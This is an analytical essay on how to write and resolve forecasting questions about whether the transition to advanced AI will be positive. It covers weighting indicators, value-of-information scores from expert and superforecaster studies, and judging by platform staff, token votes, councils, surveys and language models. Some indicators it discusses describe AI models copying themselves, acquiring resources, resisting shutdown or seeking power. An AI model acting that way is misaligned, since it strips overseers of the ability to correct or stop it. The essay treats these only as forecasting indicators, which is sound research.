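Adding a question can have the same effect as changing a weight. If the writer adds wages and they also score +0.5, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.2 because prosperity now counts twice. The "Five Years After AGI" series has at least seven questions about output, jobs, poverty and who gets the money. Metaculus doesn't average the series, but anyone who did would give economics a lot of weight without having decided to.

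One way to reduce this problem is to publish the point at which the answer changes. "Positive unless political freedom matters more than 1.375 times as much as income or longevity" is less catchy than a single number, but people with different values can all use it. Someone who thinks that no amount of money can make up for lost freedom will want a minimum for each part instead. The rule could require a total above zero and no part below −0.5. The future in this example would fail that rule regardless of income.

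Even if everyone accepts the weights, separate forecasts of each outcome don't give the chance of a positive transition, because that also depends on how the outcomes are related. Suppose "positive" requires three good outcomes, each with a 50% chance. The chance of getting all three is 12.5% if they are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and zero if two of them can never occur together.

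### Betting on a hidden quantity

*Latent variables for prediction markets* proposes a type of market that accounts for these connections. A latent variable is something people can't observe directly but infer from things that tend to vary together, as psychologists infer intelligence from several test scores. Traders would bet on the latent variable, and the market would convert each bet into bets on all the observable indicators. The paper compares this to an index fund, which lets investors bet on a whole market at once.

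A simple version would sort futures into two groups. Suppose a market gives even odds to a "good" group and a "bad" group. Free elections survive in 70% of the good futures and 20% of the bad ones. Extreme poverty nearly disappears in 80% of the good futures and 30% of the bad ones. Within each group, the two outcomes are independent. If both happen, the chance that the future belongs to the good group is:

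(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%

In the company's world, poverty nearly disappears but free elections end:

(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 50%

Nobody has to choose weights here, because indicators that better distinguish the two groups count for more. But "good" is only a label someone has attached to one of the groups. The market would track whatever makes the indicators move together, and for AI that could easily be the speed of the technology. Rapid progress might raise incomes, life expectancy, unemployment and surveillance together. The hidden quantity would then measure how much AI had changed the world rather than whether it had improved it.

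A commenter on *Latent variables for prediction markets* was extremely skeptical for another reason, arguing that events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan depend on too many connected factors for a simple model to capture. The commenter thought most of the useful information would therefore come from people betting directly on the hidden quantity. The problem is probably worse for AGI, because there are no past transitions to estimate the correlations from.

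### Hanson's welfare measure

In futarchy, a system of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, an elected legislature would define a numerical measure of national welfare. Betting markets would estimate the measure's future value with and without each proposed policy. If traders expected welfare of 104 with a policy and 101 without it, the government would adopt the policy. The market would cancel the bets that assumed the opposite decision and eventually settle the others on measured welfare.

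To answer "Will the transition be positive?", forecasters must both judge what counts as positive and predict what will happen. Futarchy separates these tasks, since voters decide through their representatives how much freedom matters compared with income, and traders only make the predictions. Question writers could do the same on a small scale by asking a representative group to choose the weights before anyone makes a forecast.

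The weights might still be bad, since a majority could give a minority's freedom no weight. A legislature would also want to revise the measure as the world changed, and traders would then have to forecast the revisions too. In the company's world, the legislature might have no real power, leaving the company to define welfare however it liked.

### Can indicators survive AGI?

Any list of indicators omits things that are hard to measure. In ordinary times this often does little harm, because many good things go together. Rich countries tend to be healthier and freer than poor ones, so income is a passable proxy for health and freedom. AI could break that connection. Governments have always needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives the public some power over them, but a state whose AI systems do the work and the fighting may not need its people.

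Adding indicators of poverty, disease and longevity wouldn't reveal what many people object to in the company's world. Question writers can reduce the risk by imagining problematic futures and checking whether their indicators would detect what is wrong with them, though this only works for problems that somebody has thought of. For the company's world, they could add a question about whether an opposition party has won a national election in the past ten years.

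People also change their behaviour once a measure matters to them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This isn't much of a threat to Metaculus's indexes yet; the Astral Codex Ten post notes that nobody cares enough about the democracy index to attack it. That could change if governments used an index to show that they were handling AI well. It is easy to set up a public list of AI incidents and leave it almost empty, and a company that controlled the news might find it cheaper to persuade people that they were happy than to improve their lives. Hanson's measure would be especially vulnerable because policy would depend on it.

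Using many indicators from separate sources makes manipulation harder, as does choosing facts that are difficult to fake, such as deaths. Neither precaution helps much if one organisation controls all the sources.

Economic indicators may also lose their meaning, even if nobody manipulates or redefines them. The "Five Years After AGI" series has two versions of its question about world GDP per head, one counting only biological humans and one that also counts digital humans. If 9 billion biological and 9 billion digital humans shared an economy of $225 trillion, GDP per head would be $25,000 in the first version and $12,500 in the second. The lower figure wouldn't necessarily mean that people were worse off, because digital humans might need very little to live on.

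The forecasts on Metaculus are $25,700 for biological humans only and $23,800 with digital humans included. With fewer than twenty forecasters on each question, the gap could easily be noise. The two questions have the same answer if there are no digital people, and forecasters give only a 4.5% chance that anyone will have copied a human mind onto a computer by then.

GDP is also a poor measure of the benefits of cheap AI services. If an AI system gave everyone excellent medical advice for free, people would be better off, but GDP could fall because they would stop paying for appointments. Infant deaths, hunger and age at death should remain meaningful measures for longer, at least while most people still have biological bodies.

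## How much can an indicator read in five years say about the end of the century?

A question writer who wants to use dated indicators of a distant outcome has to test whether they help predict it. Infant deaths, for example, will probably still be a meaningful measure in 2031, but the 2031 figure may not help predict conditions in 2100. The simplest test is to ask a forecaster how likely they think the distant outcome is now, and how likely they would think it was after learning the indicator's result. If the answers are the same, the indicator is useless to that forecaster, however easy it is to resolve.

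### Value of information

FRI turns this test into a number, the value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate it from four probabilities:

- *p*, the forecast on the distant outcome today
- *c*, the chance that the indicator occurs
- *y*, the forecast on the distant outcome if the indicator occurs
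- *n*, the forecast on the distant outcome if it doesn't.

The formula is:

value of information = *c* × KL(*y*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*n*, *p*)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the improvement in logarithmic score that a person can expect from replacing the old forecast with the new one, if the new one is right:

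KL(*y*, *p*) = *y* log₂(*y*/*p*) + (1 − *y*) log₂((1 − *y*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose the distant outcome stands at 10% and the indicator at 20%. The forecaster would go up to 18% if the indicator occurred and down to 8% if it didn't. Then KL(0.18, 0.10) is about 0.0425 and KL(0.08, 0.10) is about 0.0034, which gives:

0.2 × 0.0425 + 0.8 × 0.0034 ≈ 0.011 bits

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A 10% forecast has less, because the forecaster already leans heavily towards No:

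0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

So the indicator removes about 2.4% of the uncertainty. The reduction is small because, although the event would nearly double the forecast, there is an 80% chance that it won't happen, in which case the forecast only falls from 10% to 8%. The percentage is also easier to compare across studies than the number of bits, since FRI's absolute figures correspond to base-10 logarithms rather than base 2.

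The current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts after a Yes and after a No, weighted by the chance of each answer. In the example, 20% of 18% plus 80% of 8% makes 10%. Someone who would become more worried after a Yes must therefore become less worried after a No. The rule also limits how informative an indicator can be. If a Yes has a 20% chance, it can't raise a 10% forecast above 50%, because 20% of anything higher would exceed 10%. People easily break this rule when they answer quickly, so McCaslin and colleagues checked for violations in their survey and asked respondents to revise them.

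Value of information counts only changes in the forecast, so it can miss some kinds of learning. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. One side certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. If someone learns that one of the three has a star and another is blank, the range narrows to between 2/6 and 3/6. But a forecaster who reports the midpoint would give 5/12 both before and after, so the formula gives this news no value.

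### When would an indicator bring two people closer?

FRI's companion measure, the value of discrimination, applies to two people who disagree. Their current disagreement is the sum of what each would gain, in logarithmic score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. FRI then calculates what their disagreement would be if the indicator resolved Yes and if it resolved No, and averages the two results using a compromise between their probabilities for the indicator (the geometric mean of their odds). The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus this average. If it is negative, learning the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

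Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which an indicator removes almost all of a disagreement. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an enormous economic boom by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't (0.1% for Alice and 0.7% for Bob). They disagree about how likely the boom is, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether the boom happened would bring them almost into agreement, so the indicator removes 99.3% of their disagreement.

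If two people give an indicator the same probability of resolving Yes, it can't narrow their disagreement about the end of the century under both answers. Each person's current forecast has to equal the average of their forecasts after a Yes and after a No, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. When both people use the same weights, the gap between their forecasts also has to average out to the current gap, so if one answer narrows it, the other widens it. This rules out many obvious candidates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for example, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments and still disagreed about extinction.

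### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviewing experts would produce questions that were more informative about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 than the ones people already forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters.

In about an hour, each interviewee brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise their forecast of extinction risk. They picked the best one and repeated the exercise for later dates. This produced a conditional tree, a diagram that branches into Yes and No at each event and ends in a forecast of that risk. Although interviewees would receive $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the best questions, they still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, which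 tend to score poorly on this measure.

FRI's writers turned the ideas into 75 questions. They considered several versions of each, looked for cases where the text would give the wrong answer, and loosened some thresholds that made the event too unlikely to be informative. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The team chose 13 questions, mostly because they had scored well, for longer forecasts of about 20 minutes each. It compared these 13 with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

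The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the superforecasters.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| From the interviews: by 2050, AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| From the interviews: by 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% |
| From the interviews: by 2050, developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
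| From the platforms: OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment for superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| From the platforms: a computer passes the Turing test in a long-running public bet | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

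The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because people forecast on a Turing test out of interest, and nobody chose that question for what it reveals about extinction. The same eight superforecasters made both the quick judgments that helped select the interview questions and the longer forecasts used to score them. All eight were skeptical of AI risk, with an average forecast of 0.25%, and in a group that small one person could change an average a lot. One respondent accounted for much of the score of the best question for 2030, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it.

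McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, whose average forecast was 16.8%. The experts agreed that the question about people losing access to money and voting was the best for 2030. Their second choice, about AI systems making purchases on their own, had been picked at random from the bottom half of the list as a check on the selection, which is a good reason not to trust the exact ranking. The finding that popular questions reveal very little about extinction seems safer, at least for these superforecasters.

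These scores are all for extinction, and the ranking would be different for another long-term outcome. Someone worried about permanent rule by one company might learn a lot from a question about who owns the world's AI chips in 2031, even if the answer didn't change their forecast of extinction.

### What would change the minds of skeptics and worriers?

FRI scored indicators the same way in its 2023 adversarial collaboration, which had 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants. Nearly all the indicators would resolve by 2030, and the distant outcome was an existential catastrophe from AI (extinction or a near-permanent collapse). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

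Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for indicators. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose four for forecasts of about an hour. In a final survey, each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

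The table shows the median chance each group gave to some of the indicators and the median share of uncertainty each indicator would remove.

| Indicator, by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: skeptics | Uncertainty removed: worried | Uncertainty removed: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
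| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Testers find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

By these standards, the 2.4% in the worked example is very good. It equals the worried group's best result for 2030.

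Each group would learn most from finding out that people like themselves had changed their minds. Such an indicator is probably informative because something alarming or reassuring would have to happen first. But it is awkward to include in a set of questions, since the answer doesn't show what happened.

A large disagreement about the near future can be irrelevant to forecasts of the distant future, as with the testing requirement. The groups put its probability at 80% and 10%, but the median member of each would have kept the same forecast of catastrophe whether or not the requirement came in.

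A terrifying event can also have almost no value of information. If AI systems caused two separate disasters by 2030, with the second killing more people than the first, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave those disasters a 0.25% chance, so the question removed about 0.01% of their uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are worth watching for even though nobody expects to learn much from them.

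The best indicator for bringing the groups together was the one about self-copying AI models, which depends on a finding by METR, an organization that tests models for dangerous capabilities, or by a similar project. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this in pairs of one skeptic and one worried participant. In the median pair, the forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would reduce the gap to an expected 21.5 points. So one of the best indicators that 22 people found in two months would close about a twentieth of the gap.

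### Why did so much of the gap remain?

One possible explanation is that the indicators were poor. Most received only ten minutes' thought, and some had vague criteria. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all try to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But a question asking for four peer-reviewed examples of this had no value for the median person in either group. One participant complained that the answer was "so extremely sensitive to what counts/who's judging" that the forecast was essentially meaningless.

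Loose wording can reduce the value of information in another way, which Rosenberg and colleagues credit to Alex Lawsen. Suppose the indicator is that an AI resists shutdown. A worried forecaster may picture a system that defies a government, while a skeptic pictures a harmless program that meets the criteria on a technicality. The skeptic then has no reason to change their forecast after a Yes. Criteria that excluded the harmless cases would make a Yes less likely but much more informative.

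Early evidence may also be scarce, because the participants were forecasting in 2023, and 2030 is less than a tenth of the way from then to 2100. The skeptics' forecasts also left little room for change. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradiction, expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if a single question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably already disagree less. Alice and Bob are an exception, but this may often be true, because people who know which fact divides them can study it.

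The groups also seem to have disagreed about slower processes that no 2030 indicator could reveal. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how quickly, and their median dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart. One skeptic said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Someone who thinks this way would not be very surprised or alarmed by impressive AI in 2030.

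This last explanation has the most evidence behind it, including that the two groups' forecasts of bad outcomes were much closer together over the next thousand years. But the project can't show how much difference better indicators would have made. A question with a later date was much more informative for the worried group. Learning whether economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070 would remove 8.9% of the median worried participant's uncertainty, but only 0.02% of the median skeptic's.

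Even that result is hard to use. One worried participant said such a year would lower his forecast to perhaps 25%, because humanity would have survived it. Others would become more worried, because rapid growth would show how powerful AI had become. The value of information measures how far a forecast moves but not in which direction, so people can agree that an indicator is important but disagree about whether a Yes is good news.

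### Do forecasters change their minds as they said they would?

All these figures depend on people's predictions of their own reactions. Someone who says they would move from 10% to 18% might find a reason to stay at 10% when the indicator resolves. No one seems to have published a test of such predictions for AI risk. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2023 collaboration but not what its participants did as indicators resolved.

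McCaslin and colleagues propose running such a test once their questions start to resolve in 2030. The material for it already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's public data package, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten questions from the interview study that are open to anyone.

The closest evidence comes from scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that the collaboration had shifted beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. The scholars were describing their own behavior afterwards and hadn't made conditional forecasts beforehand, so we can't tell from these figures whether anyone changed their beliefs as much as they had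 expected to.

A proper test would have to separate the indicator's effect on forecasts from the effect of everything else that happens before it resolves. During the 2023 project, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. If one of the project's indicators had resolved in the same weeks, it would have been hard to tell which event had changed their forecasts. Asking for a forecast just before and just after each resolution would help, though not with indicators whose answers become obvious gradually.

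Indicators can also help people who took no part in the forecasting. An outsider in 2023 who thought the two groups equally likely to be right, and who used the group medians for the self-copying indicator, would start with a forecast of about 12%. A Yes would raise it to about 24%, mainly because the skeptics had thought a Yes so unlikely that the outsider would almost stop trusting them. A No would lower it to about 10%. The indicator would remove around 2.5% of the outsider's uncertainty, more than it would for the median member of either group.

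That calculation assumes that whoever is right about 2030 is also right about 2100, which nobody has established. In the XPT, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups' forecasts were too late, and a math contest is weak evidence about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks. The institute hopes to find out when more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

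## Who should decide when the wording runs out?

Indicators can change a forecast of how the transition will go, but they can't resolve the question. Someone eventually has to compare the resolution criteria with what happened and choose an answer, and a word like "positive" leaves much to that person's judgment. The question writer can do this or give the job to a platform's staff, a crowd of voters, a panel of experts, the respondents to a future survey, historians or language models.

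Whoever gets the job, forecasters have to predict the verdict as well as the events. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability *q*, and thinks the judges will say Yes with probability *a* if it happens and *b* if it doesn't. The forecaster should then enter:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, someone who is 99% sure of the event should enter only about 89%. Clear wording and obvious facts remove this problem by pushing *a* towards 100% and *b* towards zero. With "positive", people may not even agree that there is a fact for the judges to get right.

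### Letter and spirit

Accountants have a similar choice. American accounting standards rely heavily on detailed rules, while international standards rely more on general principles, such as representing a company's position fairly. Detailed rules make it easy to check whether a company has complied, until someone invents a transaction the rules don't cover. Principles can cover the new transaction, but only if people trust the accountant who applies them.

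A question writer can spell out every case in advance, or state the question's purpose and trust a judge to apply it at resolution. Forecasters usually prefer the first approach because a rule is easier to predict than a person. People who want to use the forecast care more about the purpose.

H.R. 2280 is a bill in the US Congress on buying guns for other people. A question on whether the Senate will pass it with at least 51 votes is very clear. But if Congress puts the same measure into a different bill, the question resolves No, which misleads anyone who wanted to know about gun law. A question on whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280" avoids this, but then a judge has to decide how similar the bill must be.

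One compromise is for the judge to choose the reading that fits the author's purpose where the wording is ambiguous, and to apply the wording where it is clear, even if that works against the purpose. Authors could make this easier by adding a sentence to the question that states its purpose. Most people would probably accept an exception for sources that fail. If a statistics office drops a data series and recommends a replacement, a sensible judge uses the replacement, regardless of the wording.

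People also disagree about what is clear. A sentence can seem unambiguous to its author but confuse a careful forecaster. Thousands of strangers with money at stake can't rely on a shared sense of what a question is for, the way a small group of like-minded people can.

Stating the purpose also gives little help in resolving a question about a positive transition. The author would presumably write that the purpose is to find out whether AI will turn out well for humanity, and "well" is as vague as "positive".

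### Platform staff and authors

On Metaculus, staff compare the criteria with the sources and choose the outcome. Forecasters can argue with them in the comments, and staff sometimes correct a mistaken resolution. This takes staff time, so Metaculus limits how long a question may take to resolve. The staff's main advantage is that they have little reason to favour either answer.

When the text doesn't determine an answer, staff can annul the question, which is fair to the forecasters. But a vague question about AI is the kind that staff would have to annul, and everyone would then have waited decades without getting an answer.

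People who write questions on Manifold rarely need to annul them, because they can use their own opinion as the criterion. They can resolve a market to Yes, No or a percentage, or cancel it. If they choose 30%, a share in Yes pays 30% of its full value. Percentages let them settle a question before anyone knows the answer. For example, they could promise that in 2040 the market will resolve to their own probability that the transition will turn out to be positive.

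Suppose traders think the author is equally likely to end up at 80% or 20%. The fair price is then 50%:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

If the author's probabilities in 2040 are accurate, the averaging rule for indicators makes 50% the right forecast for the transition itself too. But if the author is an optimist who would say 90% or 60% on the same evidence, the fair price is 75%, so traders have to study the author to make money.

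The author may also lose interest or die long before a distant question closes. Manifold lets authors trade in their own markets, so an author may have a stake in the answer. Its moderators can step in when an author cheats or disappears, but they can't easily show that an author's opinion is wrong.

### Votes by token holders

Polymarket pays out real money, so nobody wants one trader's opinion to settle its markets. It hands most of them to UMA, a system that uses a cryptocurrency of the same name. It works roughly like this:

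1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a bond.
2. Others have a short time, typically two hours, to challenge the answer with a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. If challenges continue, people who hold UMA tokens vote. Each person's vote counts in proportion to their tokens, and the votes stay secret until voting ends.
4. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and the others lose a small part of their tokens.

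This costs little because hardly anyone risks a bond to challenge an obvious answer. The weakness is that voters are rewarded for voting with the majority, so a voter who believes the answer is Yes but expects most others to vote No does better by voting No. This incentive is harmless when the facts and the wording are clear, because voters expect each other to answer truthfully, but when the wording is unclear, they have to guess which reading will be popular.

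In 2025, traders traded more than $200 million in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Token holders decided there was none, and the market resolved No. Everyone had seen the same photographs, but they disagreed about the meaning of the ordinary word "suit", so further research could hardly have settled the matter.

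*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a dispute over a contract on a peace deal with Iran. The contract required the peace to be "permanent", but the deal in question was an interim agreement. Nobody can observe within a few weeks that a peace is permanent. Judges can only check whether the agreement claims to be permanent, or guess how long the peace will last. The word matters more in questions about AI, where judges would have the same problem with a "permanent" loss of human control.

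Token holders may also have bets on the market they are judging. In March 2025, a much smaller market on Polymarket, about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, resolved Yes before the two governments had signed one. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. A wealthy company that wanted its takeover judged "positive" could also buy tokens and vote.

### A standing council of experts

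Parallel, which produced the AI Forecasting Dictionary, also launched an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who volunteered to rule on difficult questions for any forecasting project. Projects would submit requests to Parallel, which would manage the process and choose between requests if there were too many. The council could have any number of members because Parallel could pick at random who voted on each verdict.

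Experts can judge whether something could have been done, even if nobody did it. Someone in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program would teach itself superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, so the method would very probably have worked for Othello. But if nobody had tried it, the literal answer would have been No. The council could instead consider whether it was more than 95% confident that somebody with 2020 technology and a given budget could have done it. Forecasters would then be predicting technical progress rather than researchers' interest in Othello. This would also fix Parallel's *Angry Birds* question, where the answer depended on who entered a competition.

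The council could also compare results on an old benchmark with results on its replacement, decide whether a program's makers had built knowledge of a game into it, or even judge how promising a line of research looked. Because that last kind of ruling is an opinion, the council's founders saw that they would have to choose its judges carefully. Forecasters should find it easier to predict the thing being judged than the judges' peculiarities. That is also a good requirement for anyone judging whether the transition to advanced AI was positive. A question measures the wrong thing if its verdict is easier to predict from a panellist's politics than from the state of the world.

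*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy and posted on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, relies on a similar "resolution council". Many of its questions resolve to the council's best estimate of figures such as the computing power used for the largest AI training run or the share of GDP that goes to salaries. For one question, the council has to estimate the Chinese government's total spending on training AI models from 2024 to 2040, because China probably won't publish the figure and its mix of state and private business makes it hard to say what counts as government spending.

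Some of these estimates would take a lot of work. The list's measure of how much labour AI has automated starts with all the hours people worked in 2023 and what those hours produced. The council would estimate how many fewer hours people need in a later year to produce the same things or close substitutes. For example, perhaps 95% of the secretarial work done in 1960 has gone, because most people now type their own messages instead of dictating them. Doing this for the whole economy might need a small research project, and volunteers may not want to do one for every question.

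The same list shows where a council stops being useful. One of its questions is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power. A council could give a figure, but according to the list, it "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters", and a judge needs some advantage over the people it is scoring. A council in 2030 can look up training runs that forecasters in 2023 could only guess at. A council in 2060 would know how the transition had affected incomes, lifespans and elections, but it wouldn't necessarily know any better than we do how much self-government is worth.

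### FRI's panel on AGI

FRI makes the forecasters the judges in one question for its LEAP panel. AGI counts as having arrived when most panellists agree that it exists. To qualify, the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI asked the question in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

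The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. Someone who accepts both of the experts' medians would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%.

The 80% is also a forecast of what panellists will say. With the formula above, we can work backwards from it to the forecaster's belief about AGI itself. Suppose a forecaster expects the panel to recognise real AGI 90% of the time and to declare it wrongly 5% of the time. Then 80% implies:

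(0.80 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 88%

If a forecaster thinks the panel would never miss AGI but has a 20% chance of mistaking something less for it, an 80% forecast that the panel will declare AGI implies only a 75% chance of AGI. The forecast alone doesn't show what error rates the forecaster assumed.

One advantage of human judges is that they can ignore a single odd job that nobody had tried to automate, which could make a strict test for "every occupation" fail. The bigger difficulty is that LEAP is a three-year project. By 2050 many of today's panellists will have retired or died, and someone would have to recruit others, who may have a different idea of AGI.

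A forecast of what judges will decide can easily be mistaken for a forecast of what will happen, as it was in a report by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI asked panellists about several scenarios for AI in 2030 and reported a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised this presentation because panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match. FRI corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

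The difference can be large. One expert might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress so obvious that every panellist would recognise it. Another might be sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of panellists will call progress rapid. Both should answer 23%. But the first expert thinks there is a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while the second thinks there is no chance of that.

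### A later survey

A survey can include many more judges than a panel can. The Manifold market on whether the median for the "extremely bad" grade will exceed 5% in AI Impacts' next survey looks easy to settle because somebody will publish the number.

The creator opened the market in 2024, noted earlier surveys in 2016 and 2022, and guessed that the next might come in 2028. AI Impacts had already run another in 2023, and its median for that grade was exactly 5%. If that counted as the "next" survey, the answer was No. One automated trader bet on No for this reason when the price was 80%. It estimated the chance of Yes at about 55% if a later survey counted instead. Someone who accepted that estimate and thought the two readings equally likely should have priced Yes at 27.5%, so the price depended heavily on which survey counted as "next".

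On 8 March 2026 the price on Manifold was 64%, and the market was due to close on 1 April. About a week before the closing date, the creator decided that the 2024 survey would count, because the market was created in 2024, and extended the deadline. On 9 May the market was still open at 69%, with a deadline in 2027. AI Impacts published the survey that September, so the creator needs only the median for the right grade.

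Researchers had answered that survey in December 2024, so for more than a year traders were betting on a number that already existed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon". Anyone who had seen the data could have made a risk-free profit, though only in play money. The delay would be a nuisance for a question with a fixed deadline. The creator moved the deadline, but not everyone can do that.

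A survey's answers also depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* describes a 2023 survey in which people who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Changing the format to "1 in X" lowered the median by a factor of 750,000, to about 1 in 15 million. A writer who plans to resolve a question with a future survey should therefore specify the exact survey question and answer format.

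A survey's result also depends on who is asked. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at six leading venues. It thinks this probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less there. A survey may not produce a clear verdict either. When respondents were asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

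If a question depends on a survey taken after AGI, the intended respondents may no longer exist. Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers* is about the probability that researchers, once AGI has arrived, will give to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. By then AI systems may be doing most of the research. Somebody would have to decide whether to survey the remaining human researchers, the people who used to do the job, or the AI systems.

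### Historians

A writer could let a question about 2060 resolve according to what most historians think in 2150, instead of trusting one survey. Historians would know how things turned out, and they are used to comparing what happened with what might have happened. They could also read the question's original discussion and work out what its author meant.

But they may not agree. Economic historians spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether the early industrial revolution raised or lowered the living standards of British workers. They had wage records, food prices and the heights of army recruits, but they disagreed about which measurements to trust and how to weigh higher wages against crowded cities and long hours in factories. A question that required a consensus could have stayed open for generations.

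The writer would also have to say who counts as a historian and how many of them must agree to form a consensus. The Zelensky market relied on a consensus of journalists, which failed to settle even a question about a jacket. In the scenario where a company runs the world in 2060, most historians might work for that company by 2150.

### Language models

Models are much cheaper than any of these people. Bosse and colleagues had three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro search the web and choose an outcome for each of their 1,499 questions. The agents' answers differed on 131 questions, and a fourth agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 chose the outcome for those. When two of the three answers matched, its choice was the same as theirs 74% of the time.

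On the 100 questions that an expert checked by hand, three of which deserved annulment, the models had made four errors. Bosse and colleagues estimated the underlying rates by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample, a standard way of allowing for its small size:

(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

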